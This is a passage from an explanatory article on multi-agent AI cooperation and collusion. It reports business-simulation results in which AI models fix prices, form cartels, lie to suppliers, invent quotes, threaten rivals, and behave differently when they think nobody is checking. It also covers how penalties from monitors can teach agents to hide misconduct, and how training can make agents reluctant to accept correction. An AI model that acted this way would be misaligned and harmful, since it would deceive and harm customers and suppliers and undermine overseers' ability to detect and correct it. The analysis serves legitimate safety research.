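With η = 0.1, the expression is −0.2 + 2.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, so the agent learns to share more. If its neighbour does the same, both will soon share more than two thirds of the time, after which even ordinary learners would keep sharing. But if the neighbour always guards, y is 0 and the expression is −1.16, so the agent still learns to guard. At least in this example, the agent can share more with an undecided neighbour without continuing to share with one that always guards.

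Foerster and colleagues found that two agents learned to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when each took into account how the other learns, whereas ordinary learners ended up defecting. However, an agent has to know or estimate this, which is difficult with a stranger. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained in 2026 needed no built-in assumption about how a partner learned, but they reached cooperation only through mutual extortion.

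Neither method prevents collusion. The inequity formula counts only the players, so guilt would make a seller hesitate to undercut its rivals but not to overcharge its customers. A seller that anticipates its rivals' reaction to a price cut also has good reason not to make one.

Gallego's 2026 experiment came closer to addressing this problem because its models received scores for the whole group's results, but that group included only players.

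### Training Claude to resist other agents

Developers of language models have also tried to make agents harder to exploit. Anderson is only partly right that Claude stopped lying, forming cartels and making threats in Vending-Bench Arena when its training against adversarial agents ended.

In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic confirms that it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It says it removed this training for Opus 4.8 because it had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. The card doesn't mention cartels or threats in this context. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 seemed to have stopped lying but still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

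Removing the training also made the model easier to exploit. In the single-player version of the simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In one run, it paid over $9,000 for a worthless-sounding "membership".

At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Gullibility explains only part of this difference. The gap was smaller at a lower setting, where Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled Opus 4.8's working memory, forcing it to summarise and forget more often.

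Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was working on training that would improve business skills without the misconduct. Later models had mixed results.

| Model | Price collusion | Lied to suppliers | Average balance after a solo year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Less than earlier models | No cases found | $2,992 |
| Fable 5 | 9 of 12 runs | Yes | Less than Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 5 | All six arena games | Yes | $11,182 |
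| Opus 5.5 | Never | Yes | $9,235 |

The Fable 5 figure comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which tested both models in other business simulations and found cartels in 4 of 12 runs with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails also proposed coordination.

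Opus 5, released in July, earned more than Opus 4.7 but treated almost everyone badly. It invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. TechRepublic reports that it also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, and refunded customers only $8.54 over six arena games. Rivals that gave it the benefit of the doubt often suffered for it, and always forgiving a broken promise would have made them easy to exploit. But many of these truces were probably price agreements, and customers gain when a seller breaks one. Vending Times (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

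In its automated tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 to be its best-aligned model so far. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of its alignment assessment, and the review recommended acknowledging how little the automated tests covered settings with several agents. Anthropic says it plans to add such settings.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5, released in September, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part in it. But it still lied. In one case, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately.

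Lying and collusion can change separately, since Opus 4.8 mostly stopped lying but kept colluding, while Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but still lied. A model also doesn't need to lie to do well. Andon Labs found no lies by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which earned the most in the solo simulation, an average of $15,515.

These results don't show that training against adversarial agents causes lying or cartels in general. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may differ in other ways, and Andon Labs had already seen both behaviours in Opus 4.6. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation, and some used this to justify their actions. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because of the risk of a penalty, so it might have accepted if it had been confident that nobody was checking.

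### Could one level of trust be enough?

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that developers face a trade-off between miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They want agents that work well together without colluding and resist exploitation without starting unnecessary conflicts. He expects different kinds of training to cause different problems.

Many agents now learn to work as subagents, which carry out tasks under another agent's direction. This may make them too willing to defer to a group, and OpenAI believes it contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Rewarding agents for their individual contribution to a shared task might lead them to exaggerate their own work or hide it so that others can't take credit. Competitive training might teach them to exploit and dominate one another.

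An agent can't resolve this trade-off with a single level of trust. Suppose it accepts a proposal whenever it thinks the other party is likely enough to keep its word. It receives three proposals, with probabilities made up for illustration.

| Proposal | Chance that the other party keeps its word | Should the agent accept? |
|---|---|---|
| A peer suggests taking turns on the server | 80% | Yes |
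| A rival seller suggests a minimum price | 90% | No |
| An unknown supplier wants payment in advance | 30% | No |

A threshold of 50 percent correctly accepts the peer and rejects the supplier, but it also accepts the cartel. Raising it above 90 percent rejects the cartel, but also the peer. No threshold gets all three right, because the cartel is a problem even though the rival is telling the truth. In Anthropic's pricing game, one agent truthfully told the others that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, so better lie detection, like that of the newer Claude models in the test with the lying scout, wouldn't have helped.

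The agent also has to ask who would be worse off under the agreement, and whether they would accept it. Even an agreement between colleagues' agents can harm someone outside it, as the performance contest in the migration test did to two of the users. If developers simplified the decision by having agents trust others on a company server but not in a market, the agents could miss this kind of harm.

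Asking a human can help with both conflict and collusion, because a human with authority can approve a truce between agents or forbid them to collude. This works less well if training has made the agents reluctant to accept correction. Anderson worries that pressure to resist exploitation could make them reluctant by tying them more closely to their current goals. An agent that has learned to ignore rivals who tell it to stop may also ignore its owner.

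Anthropic argues that people don't rely only on individual judgement. People who could lose a good reputation, for example, have a reason to be honest. Agents usually have no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers them. Giving them lasting identities and records of past dealings could let a newcomer start with limited trust and earn more, but it would also help cartel members recognise and punish anyone who undercut them.

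Monitoring agents during training is not a complete solution. Anderson warns that penalising bad behaviour whenever a monitor catches it may teach agents to hide it better if the behaviour still earns a high reward. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considered it under the name "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that what the model was willing to do depended on how easily others could detect it rather than how much harm it would do.

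Limits on what agents can do don't depend on their motives. A filter like the one Anthropic uses against hidden instructions could stop an agent from disabling a colleague's account even if the agent were certain that the colleague was an intruder. A filter would have more trouble stopping a cartel, because raising a price is an ordinary business decision and the agents in the pricing game could match each other's prices without exchanging messages.
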